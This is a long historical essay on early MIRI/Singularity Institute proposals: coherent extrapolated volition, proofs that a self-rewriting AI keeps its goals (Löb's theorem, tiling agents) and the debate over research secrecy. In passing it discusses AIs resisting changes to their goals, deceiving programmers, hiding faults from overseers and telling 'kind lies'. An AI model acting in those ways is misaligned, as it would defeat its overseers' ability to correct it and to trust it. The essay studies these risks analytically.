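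Goertzel admitted that his approach would probably keep more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. A comment on the LessWrong post *A review of proposals toward safe AI* went further, saying the AI would include people's wishes to kill outsiders "unmodified" and would destroy the world. The comment overlooks the evidence test, which could remove hatred based on false beliefs, though not hatred felt by people who have their facts right. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel restated his idea in 2012 as a creative blend of different values because readers had taken aggregation to mean averaging.

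### Could anyone write it down?

The institute continued to defend CEV, but nobody turned it into a specification. Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) argued that programming in any particular moral theory would raise serious philosophical and ethical problems. Tarleton preferred a system that discovers what goals we would want it to have after reflection, and he described the parts of CEV that were still underspecified. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) reviewed evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify. It recommended theories of what people would ideally prefer, but only as a promising approach.

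Yudkowsky expected that programmers would have to teach an AI to do the extrapolation. He called writing it by hand "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He also worried that an AI might need to model people in such detail that the models became conscious. If it used cruder models to avoid this, its predictions might be biased. He had no solution and suggested asking him again in a year.

Some researchers now prefer targets that people can check. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting people's values and combining them into a "moral graph" that others can audit. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because these help with almost any goal, and allows different values beyond it.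 This standard would rule out a kind lie that a CEV system would tell if it concluded that idealised humanity approved. These proposals are easier to test than CEV, but they leave open what a superintelligence should do with the future if nobody can correct it.

### Not for the first AI

Yudkowsky no longer thinks a team should make CEV the goal of its first AGI. On Arbital, he describes it as a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with a very complicated target. He thinks the first AGI should be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job that people give it. That job might be to remove the immediate danger from other AI projects, and CEV could be a goal that everyone had agreed in advance to try next.

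The page gives several reasons. CEV would send the AI on an unsupervised, open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than a limited job. Even phrases such as "know more" depend on human values. The programmers might first need an AI that could learn what people mean by their instructions, and then tell it to carry out CEV. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone would get all this right on the first attempt, especially if AGI was twenty years away or less. In his 2023 note he said that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't try CEV at all, even if they had a long time to think about it.

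By then he had also lowered his hopes for the first machine. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one crucial engineering task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

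## The demand for proof that goals survive self-rewriting

The goal the programmers chose, whether CEV or another, would matter only if the AI still had it after rewriting itself thousands of times. The institute wanted mathematical proof that it would. This was a narrower aim than proving that the AI would never do any harm, though people often called it "provably Friendly AI", which suggests the broader one.

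### What the proof would cover

Yudkowsky and colleagues used Deep Blue to explain the kind of guarantee they hoped for. Nobody could tell from the program's code that it would beat Kasparov, but a reader could check that it looked for winning positions and not losing ones. They hoped to verify what an AI was trying to do in the same way, without proving that it would succeed. An AI can learn from a bad tactic and try another, but if it damages its own goal, it will judge any repair by the damaged goal and may see no reason to make one.

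The proof would also not show that the goal was a good one. An AI whose only goal was to minimise the number of human tumours could keep that goal through a million rewrites and kill everyone to achieve it. In 2004 Yudkowsky included this case in a list of ways to wipe out humanity. A team might learn to build an AI that preserves its goal by strict deduction, but still not understand goals well enough to choose one that would have the effects they expect.

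The programmers would do only the first part of the proving. Before each later change to its code, the AI would have to prove that the new version would pursue the same goal. Ben Goertzel suggested "provably steadfast" as a better name for such an AI in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), a blog post about how an AGI could keep its first goal system while becoming too clever for its creators to understand. A steadfast AI can have any goal, good or bad.

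### Landmines and computer chips

The standard grew out of Yudkowsky's change of mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compares his earlier arguments for accepting some risk of a basic mistake to clever reasons for stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. If there is a landmine, the reasons don't help. He decided that the only rule that could have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." This rule was awkward to follow in AI, where people respected researchers who had code, or were ready to write some, much more than those who admitted they didn't know how yet.

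Yudkowsky added mathematics, which the rule doesn't mention, in the global-risk chapter of 2006. He compared an AI's changes to its own code with the design of computer chips. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors once it has left the factory. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly, and the company wrote off $475 million. Chip engineers therefore use formal proof, in which a computer checks every step but people guide the argument, because computers couldn't find such proofs without help. A person reading a proof of ten billion steps would miss something, but a mechanical checker is as reliable on the last step as on the first. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could do both jobs, inventing large changes as a person would and checking them as reliably as a machine.

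The comparison with chips works better for the checking than for the goal. An engineer can state in one line that a division circuit's output, multiplied by the divisor, must equal the original number, but nobody could write such a line for "benefits humanity". Even with chips, engineers mostly prove the smaller parts correct and test the whole design on random inputs.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in late 2008, Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic", because he saw no other way to hit so small a target. A reader of his essay gave an example of an error that a proof would have to rule out, in which a number grows too large for its allotted memory and the value the AI puts on cheesecake jumps from 0.001 to 10^50.

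### Ten thousand rewrites

If each rewrite independently has a probability p of damaging the goal, the chance that the goal survives n rewrites is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and 10,000 rewrites, this is about 0.00005, so a programmer who was 99.9% sure of each step would almost certainly fail. With p at one in a million, the goal would survive the same number of rewrites about 99% of the time.

The 2010 paper mentioned a million code changes, and Yudkowsky sometimes spoke of a billion, so the error rate might have to be lower still:

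| Chance of error per rewrite | 10,000 rewrites | 1 million rewrites | 1 billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99.99999% | 99.999% | 99% |

Ordinary testing can't easily confirm failure rates this low. To be 95% confident that fewer than one rewrite in a million does damage, a team would need about three million trial rewrites without a failure. It would also need a way to recognise a failure, which might not show until the AI was powerful.

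All this assumes that the errors are independent, so that every rewrite brings a fresh risk. If they share a cause, the goal can be much more likely to survive. Suppose the AI uses the same checking program every time, and there is a 0.1% chance that this program has a flaw that lets harmful changes through. If it has no flaw, all 10,000 rewrites are safe, so the goal survives at least 99.9% of the time. Yudkowsky wanted proof for this reason, and not for "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling", as he put it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post of June 2013. A correct proof from true axioms has a true conclusion, so the ten-thousandth such proof is no riskier than the first. The axioms might be false, but that is one risk for the whole series.

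The AI could also lower the error rate without proof, by keeping its old version running to inspect the new one. If the old version caught and reversed 999 out of every 1,000 harmful changes, an error rate of one in a thousand would become one in a million, and the goal would again survive 10,000 rewrites 99% of the time. This works only if the old version can still understand and overrule its successor, which gets harder as the gap between them grows.

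Statistics can also do more than the three million trials suggest. For a score between 0 and 1, about 1.2 million random samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01, with less than one chance in 10^100 of a larger error. But the programmers fear a change that is harmless in 999,999 situations out of a million and fatal in the other one, and such a change hardly affects the average. The samples must also resemble the situations the AI will meet later, and nobody can draw samples from a future in which the AI is far more intelligent.

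So the calculation is a good argument for demanding a tiny error rate, but a weaker one for demanding proof. Yudkowsky's modest claim in 2013 is consistent with this. He thought that "something like mathematical reasoning" might suit certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of an AI's development, especially early on, when the AI would be changing code on an almost perfectly predictable chip.

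### Gandhi and the pill

An AI seemed likely to want to keep its goal, because it would judge any change to that goal by what it already wanted. Gandhi, for example, does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI that wants to cure patients would likewise reject new code that made it indifferent to them, since fewer patients would then recover. Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because an AI could always rewrite its own constraints. He answered that an AI able to change its goal would not necessarily have a motive to do so.

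The argument depends on Gandhi knowing what the pill does. If the label says "aspirin", his good intentions won't protect him. The AI has to predict correctly how its new code will behave, although the new code may be cleverer than the AI that approves it. The argument also protects bad goals as well as good ones, so an AI that started with the wrong goal would resist losing it. (The 2001 design, with its doubt about its own supergoal, was meant to avoid this.)

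In 2004 Yudkowsky had considered it straightforward to keep a goal fixed, but he no longer did by 2011, when the mathematician John Baez interviewed him. He gave Baez the Gandhi argument too, but said he couldn't turn it into a formal one. The usual mathematics of choosing the best action went into an infinite loop when the action was to change the part that does the choosing, and a theorem also stood in the way.

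### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a result about what a proof system can prove about itself. Take any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "the system can prove P". People who use the system presumably believe □P → P, meaning that if it proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that the system can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway:

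If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

For example, suppose P is "0 = 1". A system that could prove "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be useless. A sound system therefore can't prove that it is sound.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system has already proved □P → P. Then:

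1. If L is provable, the system can prove "if L is provable, then P". It can also prove that L is provable, because it can check its own proofs. Putting these together, it can prove P.
2. The system has □P → P, so it can conclude that if L is provable, P is true.
3. But that is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives P.

A self-modifying AI that acts only when it can prove an action is good runs into trouble when it tries to build a successor that follows the same rule. The parent can't list everything the successor will do, partly because the successor is supposed to think of things the parent can't. So it needs a general argument that the successor acts only on proofs, that what it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. If both use the same proof system, the second step requires the parent to prove that its own system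 proves only truths, which Löb's theorem rules out.

The parent can avoid this problem by building a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "everything T₀ proves is true", and repeating the step gives T₂, T₃ and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten rewrites the AI reaches T₀ and can't approve any more successors in this way. Starting at T₁₀,₀₀₀ would allow 10,000 rewrites, but each would still leave the AI able to prove less than before, whereas the institute wanted a machine that became more capable with every rewrite.

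An AI could rewrite itself without a proof, as people change their habits without proving that their reasoning is sound, but then the institute would have no guarantee that the AI's goals would survive. Yudkowsky told Baez that he didn't even know how to build a self-modifying AI that could examine itself without concluding that it couldn't trust its own proofs and should delete the part that made them.

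### From the 2011 interview to tiling agents

When Yudkowsky spoke to Baez, more than ten years into the plan, its central technical requirement still had no precise mathematical form. He could state the problem clearly but had no solution. Once he had finished writing about rationality, he wanted to spend at least a year studying mathematics before returning to the decision theory of self-modifying systems. The program would come after the theory, and if all went well the institute would then win. He thought most of the difficulty would be in working out which theorem was worth proving. He mentioned that Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with him over the summers, had once proved in 30 seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour.

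Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked on one over the next two years. They improved it considerably at a workshop with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano in November 2012, and again at a second in April 2013. The draft paper Yudkowsky announced that June describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with the same goals. The pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

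Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods could avoid the Löb problem for agents that reason by pure logic, and they extended the result to environments that the agent only partly knows but that follow fixed rules. For agents that reason with probabilities, as any real AI must, they had only a very crude version, and they described how such an agent should decide to modify itself as an open question.

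Moving from proofs to probabilities is hard because new facts can raise or lower a probability but can't undo a proof. A successor that knows more than its parent will still agree with anything the parent proved. But if the parent estimates that a bridge is 95% likely to hold, the successor may notice a crack and lower the figure to 40%. The parent should accept such changes, but it needs some way to tell a sensible change from a malfunction.

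Another problem is that a real AI lacks the computing power to compare every possible successor and choose the best. It could accept any successor that meets a set standard, but this is too weak. If the standard is saving ten people, an AI that could save 1,000 might approve a successor that saves only ten. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed a theoretical self-improving program called the Gödel machine, had proposed a rule for when a program should replace its code with something better, but Yudkowsky considered the rule underspecified.

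He admitted that the paper was very far from how a real AI would work, and compared the research to chess. Someone who can describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is still a long way from building Deep Blue. But someone who can't even do that is confused about the game and has no hope of building a good chess program.

One critic replied that he could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring, and he saw no reason to think the tiling model was closer to the truth. He guessed that there might be ten billion equally likely models and thought the institute would do more good by teaching rationality. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that he would also be interested if somebody showed how one economy could build another while keeping the prices of basic goods fixed. He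 added that a precise model at least lets people say exactly what it can't do. This is a sensible defence of early research, but the institute planned to build a working AI before anyone else, so it also needed some idea of how many steps remained.

*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) then showed that too much trust in an agent's own reasoning was as bad as too little. In what the paper called the procrastination paradox, an agent that trusts its reasoning completely has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its future self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely leave the job until tomorrow. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Agents based on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, trusted their reasoning too little to justify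 even obviously correct changes to themselves. Fallenstein and Soares had partial solutions and hoped for a complete one.

Demski's *Understanding Trust* defines trust by preference rather than proof. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other, given the chance and a particular set of possible changes. A property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to change it. These definitions cover agents that use probabilities, but researchers still have to find properties that both tile and are worth keeping.

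### Can anyone prove an AI Friendly?

Shane Legg argued in 2006 that the institute was asking for something impossible. The mathematics behind this kind of objection appears in his paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg 2006), which studies programs that learn to continue a sequence of symbols. Legg measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He showed that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Mathematicians already knew that a proof system can't prove any particular thing to be more complex than a certain limit. So although powerful predictors exist above that limit, nobody can prove how powerful any one of them is. Legg concluded that this restricts what we can learn from mathematics about intelligent systems in general.

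He was right about ability, but the institute wanted proof about goals. An engineer may be unable to prove how well a chess program plays and still prove that it never ranks a loss above a win. Similarly, no method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that prints one word and exits clearly stops. The institute could therefore limit its search to designs that were easy to prove things about.

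That reply is useful only if the institute gets to choose the design. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* cites Legg and argues that science doesn't work this way. It predicts that somebody will be experimenting with advanced machine-learning code, following whatever gives good results, when the system unexpectedly turns out to be superintelligent. The post doubts that anyone could prove such a system friendly "everywhere and always", and considers containing it the second-best option. AI has since developed more by this kind of experiment than by deduction. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and no line of their code specifies a goal.

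In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008, Legg doubted that a careful team could finish first. He added that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness isn't a separate module, and that his research was AGI research that excluded unstable designs. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Both replies are good reasons not to switch on an unproven AI, but neither makes it more likely that the institute would finish first. It was one small group among many, working on a harder problem with fewer of the available methods.

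### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

In a LessWrong discussion of the institute's strategy, Carl Shulman said that a careful team would set very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had found an attack on the SSH2 protocol for secure connections, was afraid that the team would accept a proof that a design was safe when it wasn't. The proof might contain a mistake, or it might be correct but use a bad definition of "safe". He said that both happen often in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to write such proofs.

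Somebody asked Dai why he compared Friendliness with cryptography when proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail less often. Dai gave two reasons. People can test an algorithm, so they rarely spend time trying to prove that a bad one works. It is also easier to define correctness for a sorting program than security for a code, since security has to hold against attacks nobody has thought of. He expected Friendliness to be even harder to test and to define than security. This is the best objection to the institute's standard, because it accepts that proof is desirable and possible but still gives a reason not to rely on it.

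In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he added that even dedicated security software such as OpenSSH had contained flaws that let attackers in. In another discussion, a cryptography research assistant recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that had looked sound until a student tried to implement it and found a counterexample. Mechanical checking would catch many mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't catch a bad definition.

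To add Dai's two risks to the earlier calculation, suppose there is a 5% chance that the proof is wrong and a 20% chance that the definition is. The AI then has about a 76% chance of being safe (0.95 × 0.8), whether it rewrites itself ten times or a billion. The proof removes the risk that grows with each rewrite, which would otherwise be fatal, but a 24% chance of disaster remains, and the team can't reduce it by checking the steps again.

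*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* also warned that the proof "may simply be wrong", and that any real AGI would have to stray far from the perfect mathematics it started from. It asked whether a less rigorous AI with several layers of protection might work. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many such proposals whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working when the real chance was zero. He thought people discovered this only by holding themselves to a stricter standard. He did want alarms to go off if, for example, the AI began looking for ways to deceive its programmers. But he thought a team should respond to an alarm by giving up on the whole approach, and that fixing the symptom and carrying on would be suicide.

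### From the chip to the world

A proof about code also assumes that the computer runs the code as written. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and one reader thought it would be foolish to run even a perfectly proven Friendly AI on ordinary hardware. Error-correcting memory and spare processors can make such errors very rare, so they are probably the easiest part of the problem.

The AI's goal is harder, because it refers to things outside the chip. Suppose the goal is to keep patients healthy, and the AI represents a patient's health as a number in its model of the world. It can prove that its next version will try to raise the same number, but not that the number will still measure health once the new version replaces its whole model of biology. The designers could add axioms about physics and medicine, but these might be false, and physicists have revised their basic laws before.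 MIRI (2014) acknowledged that an AI acting by itself in arbitrary domains looks particularly hard to verify. According to a 2010 US Air Force report it quoted, engineers lacked suitable methods for certifying any but fairly low levels of autonomy.

Some researchers still demanded proof after the institute gave up its plan. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI that provably meets human-specified requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They want to use advanced AI to write the proofs and to work out how neural networks work internally, and they expect this to be technically feasible soon. Machines that can find long proofs would remove an obstacle Yudkowsky described in 2006, when chip designers still had to guide every large proof by hand. But people would still have to specify the right requirements.

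## Secrecy: what the institute withheld and why

A proof that an AI keeps its goals while rewriting itself has to include a good account of how an AI can rewrite itself. The institute therefore expected some of its research on Friendly AI to help people who wanted to build an AGI and didn't care whether it was Friendly. It published its ideas about goals, risk and clear thinking, but Yudkowsky held back ideas he thought would help somebody build an AGI.

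### What came out and what didn't

Yudkowsky gave practical reasons for the institute's decision to abandon open-source development. In July 2001 he wrote that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as Linux's programmers did because Unix already existed. He added that volunteers want running code that does something impressive, which a general intelligence might not do for a long time, and that the first programmers of such a system would have to work very closely together.

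Yudkowsky still shared his theories. In April 2001 he sent *Creating Friendly AI* round for comments before its official release, and he then wrote a paper on his five levels of mind for a book that Ben Goertzel was co-editing. That paper was about how general intelligence works, the kind of writing he later became reluctant to release. But he stayed open about risk, and in June 2006 he and Hibbard argued on SL4 about drafts of the global-risk chapter and a companion chapter on human biases.

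Carl Shulman gave the clearest statement about the withheld work when a LessWrong reader asked why AI researchers saw so little of value in the institute's publications. He answered that Yudkowsky had done most of the technical work, had spent several years writing about rationality instead, and was reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building AGI.

One example is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how to choose when others can predict your choice. When readers asked him to publish it, he said writing it up would take a long series of posts. Danger was apparently another reason, since *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) quotes Anna Salamon recalling that the institute worried about whether the theory was safe to release, although it had no engineering use. According to Shulman, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the theory a major advance and was frustrated that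 the institute hadn't done more to explain it to academics.

Outsiders couldn't tell how much else the institute was withholding. One LessWrong reader guessed that the staff hadn't got far enough to have anything worth hiding. This fits with Yudkowsky telling Baez in 2011 that he still had no solution to the central problem of self-modification. But he may have had unpublished ideas about other parts of an AGI.

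By early 2013 the institute was deciding case by case what to publish. Muehlhauser said that he, Yudkowsky and a few others would meet the following week to discuss whether to publish a particular result. They planned to discuss low-risk questions in public, and Yudkowsky was already writing a series of posts on open problems in Friendly AI. His post on tiling agents that June was part of the series.

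### Algebra and differential equations

Salamon compared the institute's task to discovering differential equations before anyone careless about Friendliness discovered algebra. Algebra stands for the knowledge needed to build any AGI, and differential equations for the further knowledge needed to make one Friendly. A LessWrong reader objected that the task was absurd, because nobody can reach differential equations without learning algebra first. He thought it would make more sense to work on algebra while warning everyone about its dangers.

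He was right about the order of discovery, but that order is also the main argument for secrecy. If the careful team has to discover algebra on the way and publishes it, careless teams have everything they need while the careful team still has work to do.

One commenter concluded that anyone with good ideas about AGI should take them to the institute or a similar group instead of publishing them. Under this proposal, the group would share its own ideas with recruits only after a long probation, and probably only if they promised to stay for life. It would also watch them for signs that they might put their scientific reputation ahead of the good of the world. The institute had already turned this commenter down twice, once as a visiting fellow and once as an unpaid volunteer.

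Secrecy makes the most sense for finished code. If a project publishes an AGI that is almost ready, every group with a copy can decide for itself whether the machine is safe to start. If 20 groups have copies and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A theorem is less dangerous because nobody can run it, though it may still save a rival years of work.

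People at OpenAI later used the same argument. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and takeoff is fast, open-sourcing everything helps unscrupulous people. He still wanted to share research in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

### Nobody to check the work

Adrian Tymes, who built complex systems himself, told Yudkowsky in April 2001 that he should write notes detailed enough for someone else to build the AI from them. Tymes thought Yudkowsky would need such notes to build it at all. Gaps that an inventor doesn't notice become obvious when a stranger tries to follow the instructions. Such gaps could also be fatal if the team is relying on a proof of safety. Wei Dai feared that the team would accept a bad proof or a bad definition of "safe", and this danger is more serious if only the people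 who wrote them ever read them.

Another critic wanted the institute to work with universities. He thought a large research community could solve problems that each member had almost no chance of solving alone. He accepted that the final stage might need secrecy, but only if the people in charge had shown exceptional judgment and honesty, and he didn't think the institute's staff had.

Secrecy also made it hard to attract money and researchers. The institute needed people to take it seriously, but it considered some of the best evidence for its ability too dangerous to release, so outsiders could not tell whether it had brilliant results or none. Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who became one of the institute's main donors, said in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011) that his knowledge of its research output was limited. He thought its most important contribution by far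 was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI.

The institute replied that it had already tried to satisfy its critics, without success. When some complained that it didn't write code, it supported the open-source project OpenCog. When others complained that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, it made Goertzel its director of research. Only famous supporters such as Thiel seemed to help. This is a reason to doubt that critics would have changed their minds as easily as they claimed, but neither step gave them a research result they could check, which was what secrecy kept from them.

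A third objection was that the institute had no lead to protect. Muehlhauser himself said in 2013 that he saw no reason to expect its AGI design to be ahead of others, and that it probably wouldn't be. He wanted to build good relationships with the leading AGI researchers and share safety ideas with them, though he warned that Yudkowsky might disagree. Secrecy could still help a group that was behind overall if it alone had an important idea, but it would delay rivals only until they found the idea themselves.

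### The Manhattan Project

When people said that secret research doesn't work, supporters of secrecy pointed to the Manhattan Project. A critic replied that the project had enough reviewers of its own, because it employed a large share of the best physicists in the Western world and they discussed their work freely with one another. Shulman counted 21 past or future Nobel laureates on the project, whereas the institute had four full-time employees in February 2011.

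The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. One reader thought the institute would find secrecy easier, since no government was paying spies to watch it. Another replied that most of the Soviet spies had acted out of conviction, not for money. A team secretly building a machine to reshape the world might well include someone who came to believe that outsiders should know about it.

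A small team can keep secrets more easily than a large one, but it has fewer people to find its mistakes. The institute could not have both the secrecy it wanted and the kind of internal criticism that made the Manhattan Project work.

### Wei Dai's objection

Most of these critics wanted the institute to publish more, but Wei Dai worried that it was already publishing too much. Someone had suggested that a public project could limit itself to the safer problems, such as CEV. Dai thought it was hard to know in advance which problems were safe, and hard to stop once research had begun. He had come to fear that decision theory was dangerous and was having trouble getting even himself to stop working on it.

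He also thought that working on one problem would lead researchers to others. To make CEV precise, they have to say what a preference is, which leads them to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty, meaning how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. An AGI might need all of this to reason well. Even if the first researchers were careful, their papers would attract others who cared more about their academic reputations, and the institute couldn't control what those people published.

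On this view, recruiting people to work on Friendly AI could bring unfriendly AI sooner. Muehlhauser agreed with Dai about the risks and said that Yudkowsky did too. He added that Yudkowsky seemed set on a small, private, "basement-style" team, while he himself was still looking for alternatives. He thought open research had benefits as well as drawbacks. Dai was puzzled, because the institute had already started supporting research associates who could publish openly, and had released a list of open problems. He asked why, if the staff knew about the danger, nobody had raised it when LessWrong users were discussing whether to publish papers on decision theory.

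Vladimir Nesov proposed starting openly and becoming secret later. He thought a private project would probably never get going without a public effort to develop the basic theory and attract talented young mathematicians. Almost no theory existed yet, so he thought it was too early to close the research. He put the chance that nobody would ever solve Friendly AI at around 95% if people worked on it before the first human minds were uploaded, and 97% if they waited.

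These guesses imply that early research would raise the chance of success from 3% to 5%. Dai doubted that such a small gain justified the risk, because he had more hope for a second attempt by uploads or by people with enhanced intelligence. If that attempt had a 20% chance of success and open research cut this to 15% by bringing unfriendly AI sooner, the loss would be larger than Nesov's gain. Nesov thought the second attempt was also unlikely to succeed, so he expected a smaller loss. Dai also warned that the institute would have to stop encouraging open research long before it started the private project, because by the time the project began it might have little influence over the people it had attracted.

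### How much speed is worth how much risk

The earlier waiting-time calculation illustrates their disagreement. If a secretive team needs 20 years and faces a 3% risk each year that another project finishes first, it has a 54% chance of finishing first. If openness brings in enough help to cut the work to 12 years, but also helps rivals enough to raise the yearly risk to 5%, the chance is 0.95^12, also 54%.

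Multiplying the years by the yearly risk in percentage points gives a quick comparison. For small risks, equal products mean roughly equal chances, and both cases give 60 (20 × 3 and 12 × 5). The table shows the open team's chances under other assumptions. It beats the secretive team when its chance is above 54%.

| Open team needs | 4% risk per year | 5% risk per year | 6% risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
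| 8 years | 72% | 66% | 61% |
| 12 years | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| 16 years | 52% | 44% | 37% |

Nobody in the debate had measured either effect. The calculation also leaves out mistakes in the design. If the secretive team has a 50% chance of getting the design right and outside criticism raises this to 60%, openness gives the better chance of success even when the two teams are equally likely to finish first (32% against 27%).

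Nesov's plan combines openness and secrecy. Suppose a team does half the work openly in 6 years and the other half secretly in 10, for a total of 16 years. If the early theory doesn't help rivals, the risk stays at 3% a year and the team has a 61% chance of success, better than with either pure strategy. If the theory does help them, the team can't take it back. At a risk of 5% in every year, the chance falls to 44%, worse than with either pure strategy. The plan therefore depends on whether early theory is safe to publish, which Dai argued nobody could know in advance.

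A group can also be open about some things and not others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good. He worried more about sharing source code and scientific ideas, because this could narrow the gap between competitors just before one of them builds advanced AI. A leader two years ahead could spend six months on safety work and keep its place, but one only two months ahead could not. He also noted that talented young researchers like to publish because it shows employers what they can do, so secrecy would have been a particular handicap for an institute trying to recruit exceptional people.

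### The rule of 2018

In 2017, MIRI began a new line of research, looking for a way to build AI that people could understand and direct more easily than neural networks. It returned to secrecy in November 2018, with a stricter rule than before. Soares, by then its executive director, announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep a result internal unless it explicitly decided to release it, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

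Soares explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, so that a computer's rounding errors can't mislead anyone. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing programs that can. MIRI should publish discoveries like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but discoveries like probability theory might help others build unsafe AI, and it could take years to tell which kind a discovery was.

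Soares also thought secrecy would help researchers think more freely. They had been avoiding ideas that they weren't sure would be safe to share, and he thought these might include most of the important ones. Researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI could also save the time it spent explaining half-finished ideas to people who, in his experience, often misunderstood them.

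Soares listed costs of the secrecy policy, including fewer recruits, less outside criticism and less evidence for donors. He expected these costs to be substantial but still predicted that the policy would speed up research significantly. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the experiment was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences.

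Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He said they had been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

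Outsiders couldn't help decide which of the three explanations was right, because they hadn't seen the work. This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. MIRI didn't claim that it did, and ambitious research often fails in public too. Soares had also mentioned in 2018 that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

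Secrecy hurt MIRI's fundraising less than the critics of 2010 might have expected. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. By then it had a long public record, while the Singularity Institute had been asking for trust before it had much to show.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race to build it. In April 2025, he explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He was writing about large AI companies, but the plan he criticised, for a small, well-meaning group to build AGI first and in private, closely resembles the Singularity Institute's.

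Kokotajlo expected a company that built an AGI to hide it for months while using it to build more powerful systems. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. An AI that was good at hiding its faults would need to fool only them. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI with the wrong goals, whose makers believed it had the right ones. If they did get the goals right, they would have enough power to take over the government, and he had come to think that even good people would be tempted to abuse that power.

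He also thought secrecy no longer slowed the race, because competitors were already going almost as fast as they could. He thought secrecy would hide the project from the public better than from foreign spies. His example was that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Kokotajlo didn't want companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, but like Bostrom he wanted them to be open about other things. Once a model reached an agreed score on certain tests, its developer would have to publish what its best internal systems could do. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was using. The company would also publish its reasons for thinking the system safe, and its employees could criticise those reasons in public without asking permission. He guessed that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as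 much brainpower into checking the safety arguments.

This addresses the institute's main fear better than open source did, because outsiders could look for mistakes without getting a copy of the machine. It would have been less useful to the institute, which had ideas but no AGI for anyone to test. And arguing that a design like the institute's was safe would have required explaining how the AI worked, so publishing the argument might have revealed what Yudkowsky wanted to hide.

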